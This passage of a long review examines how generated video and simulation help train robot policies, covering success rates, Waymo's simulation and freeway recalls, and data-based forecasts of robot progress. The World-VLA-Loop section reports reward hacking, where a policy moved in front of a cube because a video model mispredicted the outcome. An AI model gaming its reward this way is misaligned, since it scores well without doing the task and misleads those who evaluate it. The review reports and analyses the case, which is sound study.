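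A follow-up, *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026), describes an operator working inside the generated scene without a physical robot. Using the model this way still requires prior demonstrations from the target robot.

### Replacing half of the real runs

Adding generated runs to a fixed set of real ones doesn't show whether a team could have collected fewer real runs. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DexTouch-WM*, tested this more directly with a robot hand covered in pressure sensors. Their model predicts video and touch. They trained policies on 200 real runs per task, then trained new copies on 100 real runs and 100 generated ones.

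One version of the model adapted to the tasks using 200 robot runs, and the other used 100 robot runs and 100 recordings of people wearing sensor gloves. Each score below is the average over four tasks, including stacking bowls and standing a bottle upright. A score of 1 means full completion.

| Policy | 200 real runs | Half imagined, model adapted on robots | Half imagined, model adapted on robots and people |
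|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| π0.5 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.494 |
| X-VLA | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.400 |

The FTP-1 result looks good, since the policy lost only 0.037 after giving up half of its real runs. But Qin and colleagues do not report how well it did with 100 real runs and nothing else. That score is needed to calculate how much of the lost ground the imagined runs recovered:

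share recovered = (mixed score − score with 100 real) / (score with 200 real − score with 100 real)

The imagined runs gave about 80% of the gain that the real runs they replaced would have given if FTP-1 would have scored 0.55 with 100 real runs alone, but about 10% if it would have scored 0.69. A copy trained on 100 real runs and 100 recoloured ones would also be a useful comparison, given what recolouring achieved in *RynnWorld-Teleop*.

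The imagined runs again reused the first frame and recorded movements of real runs, so someone still had to collect those. The model adapted only on robots had also learned from 100 real runs per task that the policies never received. With about ten trials per task, most differences in score could be due to chance, but X-VLA's drop from 0.6 to zero on the bottle task probably wasn't.

### Learning new tasks by predicting them

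DreamZero offers a different kind of evidence because it doesn't need a synthetic dataset. It predicts video frames and movements together while it works. Ye and colleagues tested it on ten tasks that were absent from its 500 hours of robot data. It averaged 39.5% progress, versus 16.3% for the best of the vision-language-action models (VLAs) that had already trained on thousands of hours of other robots' data. VLAs trained on only the same 500 hours made less than 1% progress.

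Progress is an easier standard to meet than success, and the better VLAs made some of theirs by reaching for an object and grasping it regardless of the instruction. DreamZero did much better at removing a hat from a mannequin, scoring 85.7%. On a separate set of 20 unfamiliar tasks with a Franka arm, it made 49% progress but completed only 22.5% of its attempts, while the two pretrained VLAs completed 12.5% and 7.5%. DreamZero's gap between progress and completion fits Jang's admission that the robot tends to approach objects sensibly but not carry out the task accurately.

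The quality of the video model mattered a lot. On simple picking and placing, a version with 14 billion parameters made 50% progress and one with 5 billion made 21%, partly because the smaller model predicted things that could not happen. VLAs of similar sizes made no progress. The variety of the robot data also mattered. The larger model made 50% progress with 500 hours of varied recordings, but 33% with 500 hours of repetitive ones. Ye and colleagues think the model needs variety to learn which movements go with which changes in the picture.

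DreamZero was also trained on new video of nine of the ten unfamiliar tasks, with eight recordings per task and no record of the movements. Twelve minutes of video of people doing the tasks raised progress from 38.3% to 54.3%, a relative gain of 42%. Twenty minutes of video of another robot raised it from the same baseline to 55.4%, a relative gain of 45%.

If the gains are real, they support Jang's case for recording people, because the new information came from bodies unlike the robot's and included no movements to copy. But the result isn't evidence about generated video, since a camera recorded all the footage. The gains are also not very certain, because the three averages have standard errors of 8 to 10 points, and each gain is less than one and a half times the standard error of the difference. The comparison model was apparently the original DreamZero, without the extra training the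 other two received.

### Whether the robot has to imagine the future

World action models such as DreamZero may benefit from learning to predict frames, from predicting them during a task, or from both. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) separated these possible benefits in *Fast-WAM* by building versions of one policy on the same pretrained video model. Two versions generated future frames during the task. The main version learned to predict frames in training but did not predict them when running on the robot. Another version was never trained to predict frames with the robot data.

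On RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated two-armed tasks, the main version, which skips imagining future frames when it acts, succeeded 91.8% of the time. The two versions that imagined them succeeded 90.6% and 91.3% of the time, and a version trained without frame prediction succeeded 83.8% of the time. On a real towel-folding task with 60 hours of demonstrations, that last version succeeded only 10% of the time, far below the others. The main version took 190 milliseconds per decision, compared with 810 for the slower of the two that imagined frames.

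These results don't show a benefit from generated data. The model learned to predict only frames from the robot's own recordings, so the training objective extracts more from the existing data. The objective may also keep the network from forgetting what it learned from web video. Every version started from the same video model, so the experiment can't show how much that web video contributed.

In November 2026, *iWAM*, by Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, challenged the conclusion that imagined futures are unnecessary. They found the same small differences when the test resembled the training data. They then trained policies on DROID, a collection of 95,000 real runs from 564 scenes, and tested them in new places. On three real tasks, the policy that generated the future succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the one that skipped this step. For towel folding, the rates were 70%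 and 10%.

Both policies used the same pretrained video model, which could predict sensible futures in the new places. Both therefore had knowledge from the web, but the policy that skipped the prediction apparently made poor use of it. On three related simulated tasks, that policy succeeded 9.2% of the time, while π0.5, which also predicted no frames, succeeded 65% of the time. Skipping the prediction therefore can't be enough by itself to make a policy fail that badly, and something else may have contributed.

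Kapoor and colleagues also found that the robot doesn't need a finished video. In training, their method runs the generating process backwards to find the random noise that would have produced the recorded future, then trains the action network on the video model's internal activity during a single step from that noise. On the robot, it starts from new random noise and takes one step. This policy succeeded 85.0% of the time on the real tasks and responded about six times faster than the policy that generated the full video.

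Matching the noise to the recording keeps the training data consistent. With different noise, the video model might generate a future in which the gripper closes early around the arms of a pair of tongs, while in the recording it closes later at the hinge. The action network would then learn to ignore the video model's predictions.

The results are consistent if learning to predict frames is enough in familiar settings, but some kind of prediction during the task helps the robot use outside knowledge in unfamiliar ones. Most of the tasks in *iWAM* involve picking things up and putting them down, so the evidence is stronger for new places than for new motions.

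### How often the video gets the physics wrong

Web video can contribute physical knowledge only if the model has learned the physics correctly, and the usual scores for generated video are a poor guide to whether it has. Gu and colleagues trained their model on simulated scenes with uncluttered tables and tested it on cluttered ones. Every score comparing its output with the true video got worse, and a standard measure of how far generated clips differ from real ones rose from 7.6 to 20.2. Yet the model's overall score on WorldArena, a 2026 benchmark for robot world models, rose slightly, from 61.8 to 63.5.

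Qin and colleagues could check contact directly because they had pressure readings. They kept the robot data at five hours and added up to 100 hours of data from people wearing sensor gloves and handling objects in different tasks. Scores for the pictures' attractiveness and clarity hardly changed, but the overlap between the predicted and actual contact areas (the area in both divided by the area in either) rose from 0.42 to 0.59. The first ten hours of human data made almost no difference, and most of the gain came between ten and 50 hours.

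This is good evidence that a model can learn about contact from outside the robot data. Even with 100 hours of human touch data, though, the predicted and actual contact areas overlapped by only 59%. Better contact predictions also didn't reliably produce better training data, since most of the policies scored lower when trained on the half-imagined sets.

Video models also tend to show robots succeeding more often than they really do. In one of Qin and colleagues' generated worlds, π0.5 scored 0.95 at placing shoes, compared with 0.45 on the real robot. A policy trained on such video may copy movements that only appear to work.

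Generated video with more realistic physics seems to make better training data. In 2025, Jang and colleagues scored eight video models on whether their clips followed instructions and looked physically plausible, and found that policies generally did better when trained on clips from higher-scoring models. The best scores for physics on new kinds of action were about 65 out of 100. However, other AI models did the scoring, and they could miss small errors, such as a gripper that stops a centimetre short of a mug.

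### Using a simulator to reject bad clips

*Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that are easy to miss in a flat picture. The arm may bend in a way its joints don't allow, or the gripper may appear to touch an object that is really behind it. In one of its examples, the gripper is in the wrong place but the generated video shows the task succeeding anyway.

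Their method checks each clip against a physics simulator:

1. Software rebuilds the objects and camera position in a simulator from a few photographs.
2. Programs written by a language model perform each task 100 to 150 times in the simulator.
3. These runs train a video model and an inverse dynamics model, with everything except the arm and the objects blacked out.
4. An image editor makes realistic starting images with varied object positions, and the video model generates clips from them.
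5. The inverse dynamics model recovers the movements, and the simulator replays them.
6. The program keeps only the runs that complete the task in the simulator.

The team tested policies on seven tasks, including pressing a button, sweeping up rubbish and slicing a sausage. π0.5 succeeded 55% of the time when trained only on runs that had passed the check, 42% when 20% of the training runs had failed it, and 24% when half had failed it. This test doesn't show whether the bad runs themselves did harm, because each one also seems to have replaced a good one.

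The simulator is an outside source of information because it supplies physical rules that the video model hasn't learned reliably, while the video model supplies realistic pictures. Policies trained on the raw simulated runs succeeded less than 10% of the time. That is a weak baseline, because the team didn't try to make the simulated background realistic, and MolmoBot did far better with varied simulation alone. Still, the comparison suggests that knowledge from web video made the simulated experience much more useful.

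The check has the same limits as the simulator. If developers can't simulate a shoelace properly, replaying a generated run won't reveal whether the bow would have come undone. Filtering therefore helps most with rigid objects and hinges, where simulation already works fairly well, and least with soft materials, where video models should have the greatest advantage.

### Whether a generated run is worth a real one

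*Grounded-Dreamer* allows the best check of Yuke Zhu's reported claim that a generated run is worth almost as much as a real one, because Jiang and colleagues also trained policies on a small number of real runs alone. The success rates below are averages over the seven tasks, with 20 trials per task:

| Training data per task | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 real runs | 9% | 14% |
| 50 real runs | 54% | 64% |
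| 50 generated runs | 43% | 55% |
| A few real runs and 50 generated | 53% | 66% |

If "a few" means the same five real runs, adding the 50 generated runs helped as much as adding about 45 real ones. That is an exchange rate of 1.1 generated runs per real run, as good as the best rates for physics simulation. Used alone, the generated runs were worth about 40 real ones, assuming that success rises linearly between five and 50 real runs. If it rises fastest at the start, as is common, they were worth fewer.

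In rooms with new lighting, backgrounds and tablecloths, π0.5 succeeded 49% of the time after training on generated runs and 16% after training on real ones. The team had varied those features in the generated images but not in the real recordings, so the result mainly shows that editing images is an easier way to add variety than changing a physical room.

Zhu's claim therefore holds for small numbers of generated runs that have passed a simulator's check. It probably doesn't hold for large numbers, because on the two tasks where Jiang and colleagues kept adding runs, the success rate levelled off at about 150 runs. It also doesn't hold for unchecked runs in general. In *RynnWorld-Teleop*, policies trained on generated runs succeeded only 69% to 83% as often as policies trained on the same number of real runs, even though the movements in the generated runs were real.

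## Whether synthetic experience can make robots dependable

A robot that succeeds 80% of the time would be little use in a kitchen, though it can look impressive in a laboratory. If it had to put away 50 dishes a day, it would mishandle ten, and someone would have to stay nearby to help.

Longer jobs are harder still, because one failed step can spoil the whole job. If a job has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. A ten-step job succeeds about 82% of the time when each step succeeds 98% of the time. To raise that 82% to about 99%, a developer has to cut failures from one step in 50 to one in 1,000.

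Retrying can make up for some failures. A robot with an 80% chance of success at each try would succeed within two tries 96% of the time, provided it notices when the first try fails and the second is just as likely to work. But a robot that misjudges where a transparent glass is will probably misjudge it again, and a broken glass allows no second try. Retrying worked well for Yin and colleagues' peg-inserting robot partly because dropping a peg does no damage.

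Once a policy has learned the ordinary cases, many of its remaining failures come from unusual ones, such as two wet plates that stick together. If that happens once in 1,000 runs, a set of 100 demonstrations has less than a 10% chance of containing it. ABC-130K, the largest open teleoperated collection, averages only about 690 runs per task, which raises the chance to about one in two. Even then, a single example would probably not teach the policy what to do.

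### Whether a simulator can supply rare events

In a physics simulator, a developer can start every tenth run with stuck plates, so that the policy encounters them a hundred times as often as it would in a kitchen. But the developer first has to think of stuck plates and model how they stick. Randomization can produce combinations nobody planned, such as a slippery plate at the edge of a dim table, but only from features the simulator represents.

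A video model's training footage may include stuck plates even if no one listed them. But if the model generates events about as often as they occur in that footage, stuck plates will still be rare in its output unless someone asks for them. The model mainly saves developers the work of building an event, and they still need to find out which events matter. Deployed robots can reveal those events, which is one advantage of Goldberg's plan to learn from robots at work.

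### What driving shows

Driving is the fullest test of synthetic experience so far, because companies have both large fleets and enormous amounts of simulation. Pressman reported in *Google's Waymo Reaches 20 Million Miles of Autonomous Driving* (2020) that Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had driven 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020. At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 800,000 hours, or four times Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting data. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said there was "no way to avoid" real-world experience.

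A person was also ready to take over during most of the early driving. In Waymo data from Phoenix up to September 2020, only 65,000 of 6.1 million automated miles, about 1%, had nobody behind the wheel.

Waymo's early simulation mostly repeated and varied situations its cars had already encountered. Waymo (2017) described 25,000 virtual cars that practised hard cases from the road or drove old routes again, covering 2.5 billion miles in a year. Waymo (2018) described "fuzzing", which recreates a real encounter and changes it to make it harder. According to Waymo (2020), the company had driven more than 15 billion simulated miles by September 2020, about 750 for every real mile.

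Replayed recordings are poor practice for a simulated car because the other cars don't react to what it does. Waymo explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which other traffic does react, so if the simulated car brakes, the car behind it brakes too. The company reports millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation, but doesn't make clear how long the simulated driving took.

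Waymo (2026) built its newest simulator, the World Model, on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. After further training, it produces lidar readings (distances measured with lasers) as well as camera images. Engineers can control the car's movements, rearrange the road and other traffic, or describe a scene in words. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car would have sensed. Simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. This approach rests on the same argument that Joel Jang makes for robots, that a model can learn from other people's video about events its developer's own machines have never recorded.

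Other driving companies have taken a similar approach. In 2025, London-based Wayve presented GAIA-2, a video world model that generates matching views from several cameras and lets engineers specify the weather, the traffic and the car's movements. The same year, Tesla showed a neural simulator that generates a car's camera views as the driving policy steers. Tesla can train it on footage from customers' cars, so it too starts with a huge supply of real driving data.

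### Failures that simulation did not prevent

*What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injuries. A machine that practises heavily in simulation can therefore be dependable at avoiding injuries, which matters most on a road. These figures can't show how much simulation contributed, because Waymo has no comparison fleet that trained without it.

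Waymo doesn't think simulation is enough. Its post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two training loops. In the inner loop, the driving policy learns by trial and error in simulation. In the outer loop, software flags poor driving on real roads, generates better alternatives as training data, and tests the improved policy in simulation before release. Waymo concludes that "no amount of simulation" can reproduce the range of situations a car meets when it is fully in charge. Before its driverless fleet grew, the company relied heavily on data from human drivers. It also uses separate software to check the policy's plans before the car acts on them, so the car's reliability doesn't come from training alone.

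In 2026, several kinds of failure occurred despite all of this. On 20 April, two months after Waymo published its simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from places likely to flood.

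Nobody outside the company knows whether it had simulated floods on faster roads. But the car did detect the water, so the failure was in deciding how to respond, and being able to simulate a flood isn't enough to teach a car to stop for one.

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes is more revealing, because roadworks are common and the company knew about the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of cars entering freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Near San Francisco, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on one day. According to the filing, the cars failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed the software in June to correct both faults.

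*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Those three came days after another update meant to reduce the problem (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides nationwide. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a remedy in late November. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

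Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a similar pattern with school buses. Regulators are examining whether a software update failed to stop Waymo cars from passing buses with flashing lights, because most of the violations came after the update.

Eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days is a low rate for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week. It is at most about one per million miles, counting city streets as well as freeways. But Waymo tests its improvements in simulation before releasing them, so the updates presumably passed, and simulating a known kind of failure was not enough to remove it. The simulated closures may have differed from the real ones in some important way, or there may have been too few of them.

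### How far driving resembles handling objects

World Labs points out that driving involves a much simpler body and less complex tasks than general robotics. A car also has to avoid touching things, so its simulator mainly has to predict how traffic moves and what the sensors would record. It can leave out most of the contact that makes handling objects hard to simulate. Based on this comparison, synthetic experience should be less effective for household robots than for cars.

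A household robot's mistakes, such as dropping a towel, usually do much less harm than a car crash. Developers of robot arms can therefore get much more of their failure data from real practice than car companies can, provided that they keep people and fragile objects out of the way.

### Practising inside a generated world

A policy needs practice that includes mistakes to become more dependable. Reinforcement learning provides this practice, and several groups have tried to run it inside video world models. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) began with a flaw in one such model, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2. When a gripper narrowly missed an object, the model often generated a video of a successful grasp.

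Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, which encourages models trained on them to predict success for actions that would fail. A model trained only on examples of a cup rising after a gripper closes near it will predict a rising cup even when the gripper is a centimetre off. A policy that practises on those predictions gets rewarded for bad grasps. Adding near misses to the training data would help more than adding random failures, because a gripper waving far from the cup doesn't show how far off a grasp can be before it fails.

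World-VLA-Loop works in four steps:

1. The team records successes and near misses. The first dataset has 35,000 simulated runs across 23 tasks, and each new task needs about 50 successes and 50 failures.
2. The video model learns to predict the next frames from the robot's movements and to score whether the task has succeeded.
3. A policy practises in the generated video, which replaces a physics simulator.
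4. The improved policy runs on the real robot, and its successes and failures go back into the video model's training data.

The model minimises one combined error:

L = L(video) + λ × Σ (predicted success − actual success)²

Here λ sets how much the score matters. Learning to score also improves the video, because the model has to separate success from failure internally. Liu and colleagues tested this by feeding recorded movements into the model and checking whether the generated video ended in the same result, success or failure, as the real run. On real-robot data, the results matched 90% of the time with the full method, 80% without the scoring, and 54%, little better than chance, without near misses in the training data.

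During practice, the program compares attempts in groups of eight. In the usual version of this method, each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets a score of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the movements in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all fail, the policy learns nothing from the group.

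On real robots, the policy's success rate at putting a cup on a plate rose from 13.3% to 36.7% after one round of practice and to 50.0% after two. Pushing a cube into a dustpan rose from 26.7% to 40.0% and then 53.3%. With 30 trials per result, the overall gain for the cup is probably real, but the second round added only four successes on each task.

In the first round, the policy also learned to move in front of the cube, because the model predicted the result of that movement incorrectly. This is reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing the task. A fixed video model is especially vulnerable to it, because reinforcement learning keeps pushing the policy towards whatever scores well, including movements missing from the model's training data. Adding real runs of the new policy to that data corrected the error, so the real runs in step 4 are essential to the method.

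The team also tested the method with a physics simulator standing in for the real world. Practice in generated video cut the average failure rate on six tasks from 17% to 4%. Policies that practised in the simulator itself failed about 1.4% of the time, averaged over larger sets of tasks that included these six. This rough comparison suggests that practice in a learned world can remove most failures but still leave about three times as many as practice in an accurate one.

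Both real tasks were short, and the video degraded badly beyond about 300 frames, so the team left longer tasks for later. A final success rate of 50% is also far from dependable. As a policy improves, it has less to learn from ordinary practice of this kind, since at 99% success 92% of the groups of attempts would contain no failure. Developers would have to start more attempts from difficult situations, which they would again need to identify.

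### Practising on real robots

The alternative is to let the robot practise on real objects. Physical Intelligence did this in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), using a newer version of its general policy. The robot attempts a task, and a person sometimes takes over to correct it. A second network learns to estimate how close the robot is to success at each moment. The policy then trains on all the data, with each action labelled as better or worse than expected. When the policy runs on the robot, it receives the "better" label, which prompts it to produce actions of that kind.

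On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of jobs the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. The company also used the policy to make espresso for 13 hours and to fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Long runs are better evidence of dependability than 30 separate trials, because they include whatever goes wrong over a working day.

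Practice in generated video hasn't yet produced results like these, although the comparison isn't fair, because Physical Intelligence started with a much stronger policy and had far more real data. Halving the failure rate also leaves a lot to do, since getting from one failure in ten to one in 1,000 would take between six and seven halvings.

Real practice becomes a slow way to find failures as a robot improves. A robot that fails once in 1,000 two-minute jobs would work for about 33 hours between failures, though a fleet of 100 such robots would encounter one about every 20 minutes. Synthetic experience could help most once the fleet has found a failure, because a simulator can then produce thousands of variations for the policy to practise on, as in Waymo's outer loop. This requires simulating the failure accurately, which is much easier for a misplaced box than for a tangled sleeve.

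### Simulated worlds as tests

A simulated world could also make robots more dependable by showing which policy to deploy. For this it doesn't have to teach anything, but its scores have to agree with reality. Researchers often measure the agreement with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the policies in simulation with their order on real robots:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the orders match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. If four policies score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in simulation but 20%, 30%, 50% and 60% in reality, ρ is 1 even though every simulated score is at least 30 points too high.

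In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind ran eight versions of its Gemini Robotics policy in video generated by its Veo model and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials on five two-armed tasks. The generated tests predicted which versions would do better, including in scenes edited to add unfamiliar objects or backgrounds. They also exposed unsafe behaviour without putting anyone at risk.

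World Labs reports that its physics-based simulations predict the relative performance of policies and the conditions in which they fail. If this holds widely, developers could save real-world trials for conditions that look dangerous.

A simulator that ranks policies well may still be poor at predicting which task a robot is ready for. In the assembly experiments of Yin and colleagues, the camera policies scored best in simulation on the drawer, then the peg, then the table leg. On the real robot, the order was peg, table leg, drawer. The rank correlation (ρ) between the two orders is −0.5, though three tasks are too few for a reliable estimate.

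Absolute scores matter more as policies get better. Video world models tend to be optimistic, as the touch model of Qin and colleagues was about placing shoes. Even a model with no such bias would struggle to measure high reliability. Suppose it predicts the right outcome 90% of the time for both successes and failures, about as well as World-VLA-Loop's model did on real data. Then:

apparent success = 0.9 × true success + 0.1 × true failure

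If a video model misjudged one run in ten, whether a success or a failure, a policy that succeeds 99% of the time would appear to succeed 89.2% of the time, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time would appear to succeed 89.9% of the time. Telling them apart would take nearly 30,000 generated runs per policy, compared with about 1,000 real ones. More runs would not help if the model missed the same failure every time. Such tests can identify bad policies but can't yet certify that a policy is dependable.

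### What would count as evidence

A study of whether synthetic experience raises reliability would need to start with a policy that is already good, because raising success from 40% to 70% may only mean that the robot has learned the ordinary cases. A better experiment would take a policy that fails 1% of the time, train one copy on extra synthetic experience, train another on the same amount of extra real experience, and leave a third unchanged. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,700 trials per policy. At two minutes per trial, ten robots could test one policy in about 16 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

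The researchers could also stage rare events and combine the results:

overall failure rate = Σ (how often each event occurs × how often the policy fails when it does)

If stuck plates turn up once in 1,000 runs and the policy fails on 90% of them, they add 0.09 percentage points to the failure rate. If wet glasses turn up once in 50 runs and the policy drops 20% of them, they add 0.4 points, so training should address the glasses first. Synthetic practice can reduce how often the policy fails on each problem, but how often each problem turns up has to be measured on robots at work.

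The most convincing test would use events that the simulator's developers had not thought of. The researchers could finish the synthetic training, put the robots to work, and have people outside the project record every new kind of failure over several months. If the copy with synthetic practice also handled those events better, it would have learned something more general than how to handle a list of known problems. Waymo could provide similar evidence by publishing how many times its cars enter closed lanes per million freeway miles, before and after each update that it develops in simulation.

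## What the evidence implies for forecasts of robot progress

Sergey Levine's median estimate for when robots will run a household by themselves is 2030. Rodney Brooks, who began building humanoid robots in 1992, expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036. They disagree partly about what kinds of data robots will learn from and how quickly robots will get it.

### Dated forecasts and the data they assume

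Levine gave his five-year estimate in September 2025, only after Patel pressed him for a number. He had in mind a demanding job, in which the owner would tell the robot once to have dinner ready at six, do the laundry on Saturdays and ask each Monday what shopping to do. The robot would then carry on for six months or a year.

The date is based on the assumption that robots will soon collect data while they work. Levine hoped that companies would start using robots for some useful job within a year or two, with people nearby to correct them, and widen the range of jobs as the robots improved. He expects faster progress than self-driving cars made after 2009, partly because AI models now have some common sense. For example, a model can guess from a "slippery" sign that a robot might fall, even if no robot has fallen there before.

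Robots have taken this first step in at least one narrow job. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, describes a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Levine's date depends on how quickly jobs like this lead to harder ones.

In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Ken Goldberg said humanoids would not be working as surgeons or butlers within the next ten years. He also thinks robots will need much more than 100,000 years of data, because physical work is more complex than language.

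Brooks objects to the kind of data as well as the amount. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that AI learned speech, images and text so well because engineers had already worked out how to record and transmit them in forms that people could understand. Nobody has done this for touch, which human hands rely on heavily. If he is right, even 100 million hours of video would lack essential information about touch. He concluded that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

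In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) forecasts that robot dexterity in 2036 will be "pathetic" compared with human hands, though he allows that it may improve a lot. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030, and hopes for 2040 at the latest.

Touch probably matters more for reliability than for whether a robot can do a task at all. Rivière and Denain describe a Physical Intelligence robot that unlocked a door with a key, apparently without force sensors. But the company's robots averaged only about a 52% success rate on the set of hard tasks that included the key.

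Forecasters outside robotics are closer to Levine. By July 2026, 112 people had answered *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* on the forecasting website Metaculus. They put the chance of such a robot at 74%, up from 45% the previous October. The robot would have to cost less than $20,000 and learn new tasks from video, but one that learned badly might still qualify. On the prediction-market question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, the chance of one before 2030 was 49% when last recorded in December 2025.

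### Counting doublings

A simple model shows how much these dates depend on data:

years = log₂(T / (m × D)) / g

Here T is the number of hours of training data robots need, D is the number they have, and g is how many times a year D doubles. The multiplier m is how many real hours each hour of real data is worth once developers add synthetic data, so m = 1 means synthetic data doesn't help.

Goldberg's 100,000 years, the time a person would need to read a language model's training data, comes to about 877 million hours. The largest published collections, from NVIDIA and Build AI, each hold about a million hours of people at work. Going from one million to 877 million takes 9.8 doublings. The table also shows smaller starting points, two of which count only robots:

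| Starting point | Doublings needed (also years at one a year) | Years at two a year | Years at one a year, m = 10 | Years at two a year, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 hours of people (NVIDIA, Build AI) | 9.8 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 500,000 hours of people (Generalist) | 10.8 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| 193,000 hours of robots sorting parcels (Ambi) | 12.1 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| 3,553 hours of robots doing varied tasks (ABC-130K) | 17.9 | 9.0 | 14.6 | 7.3 |

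Counting from December 2026, the first row gives dates from early 2030 to late 2036, a range roughly as wide as the gap between Levine's and Brooks's forecasts. The 2030 date requires fast growth, a large multiplier, and human video that is worth as much per hour as robot data.

A tenfold multiplier saves 3.3 doublings from any starting point, which is 3.3 years at one doubling a year and 1.7 years at two. Raising growth from one doubling a year to two saves 4.9 years in the first row. A forecaster would therefore learn more from knowing how fast the data will grow than whether synthetic data makes each real hour worth five hours or ten.

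### How fast the data is growing

Language models set a high standard for growth in training data. Potter cites Epoch AI's finding that their training datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But language model developers could download existing text.

Collections of human video have recently grown even faster, though from a small base. According to Labellerr, Build AI's collection grew from 10,000 hours in November 2025 to 100,000 in December and a million in April 2026, which is 6.6 doublings in five months. But NVIDIA's collection, announced seven months later, was about the same size, so the largest published total had hardly grown.

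Generalist had 270,000 hours of training data in November 2025 and reported half a million the following April. The company said in November that collection was accelerating, but it was already adding 10,000 hours a week, and that pace alone would have brought the total to nearly 490,000 by April. The growth therefore doesn't show much acceleration, even though it works out to about two doublings a year. At a constant 10,000 hours a week, the next doubling would take almost a year and the one after that almost two. Reaching 877 million hours would take nearly 1,700 years.

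Open robot data has grown even more slowly. The largest open collection held about 2,000 hours in 2023 and 3,553 hours in June 2026, which is less than double after more than two years.

Adding up the private collections wouldn't give a reliable total, because more than one company may count the same hours. Scale AI's *Expanding Our Data Engine for Physical AI* reports more than 100,000 hours and names Physical Intelligence and Generalist among the company's customers.

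Figure's phone app was receiving 43,200 hours of video a day in August 2026, by far the fastest published rate. At that pace, collecting 877 million hours would still take 55 years. To double the total twice a year for five years, the world would have to record about 440 million hours in the final six months, which would require about 300,000 people to film themselves for eight hours every day. A large company could perhaps organise that, but doubling twice a year for that long is an optimistic assumption unless robots or smart glasses record much of the data as a by-product.

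### What synthetic data does to the date

In the small experiments on mixing simulated and real demonstrations, the multiplier was sometimes around ten, but it shrank in the block-pushing study as the team added real data. The difference between a multiplier and a fixed addition grows very large over ten doublings. If synthetic data were worth a fixed nine million real hours, it would turn today's one million hours into ten million, which looks like a tenfold multiplier. But with real data doubling every year, it would bring forward the date of reaching 877 million hours by only about five days.

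Synthetic data would help much more if the multiplier kept growing. If m and the amount of real data both doubled every year, the effective total would quadruple every year, and the wait in the first row would fall from 9.8 years to 4.9. For m to keep growing, simulators would have to keep getting more accurate or more varied, since running the same ones for longer eventually stops helping.

For tasks that robots can learn entirely in simulation, the model hardly applies, because developers can buy the data all at once. At the $2 to $5 an hour that Ai2 paid, 877 million simulated hours, or about 100,000 years, would cost between $1.8 billion and $4.4 billion. Simulated walking is cheaper. NVIDIA's SONIC project produced 400 years of practice in about 21,000 GPU hours, so 10,000 GPUs could produce 100,000 years in about three weeks.

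### When AI agents build the simulations

*SimScale* showed that AI agents can now do some of the work that has limited the supply of useful simulations, such as designing objects. As agents get better at programming and at checking their own work, a single researcher should be able to produce far more simulated tasks. The multiplier could grow with general AI progress, even if nobody collected robot data any faster.

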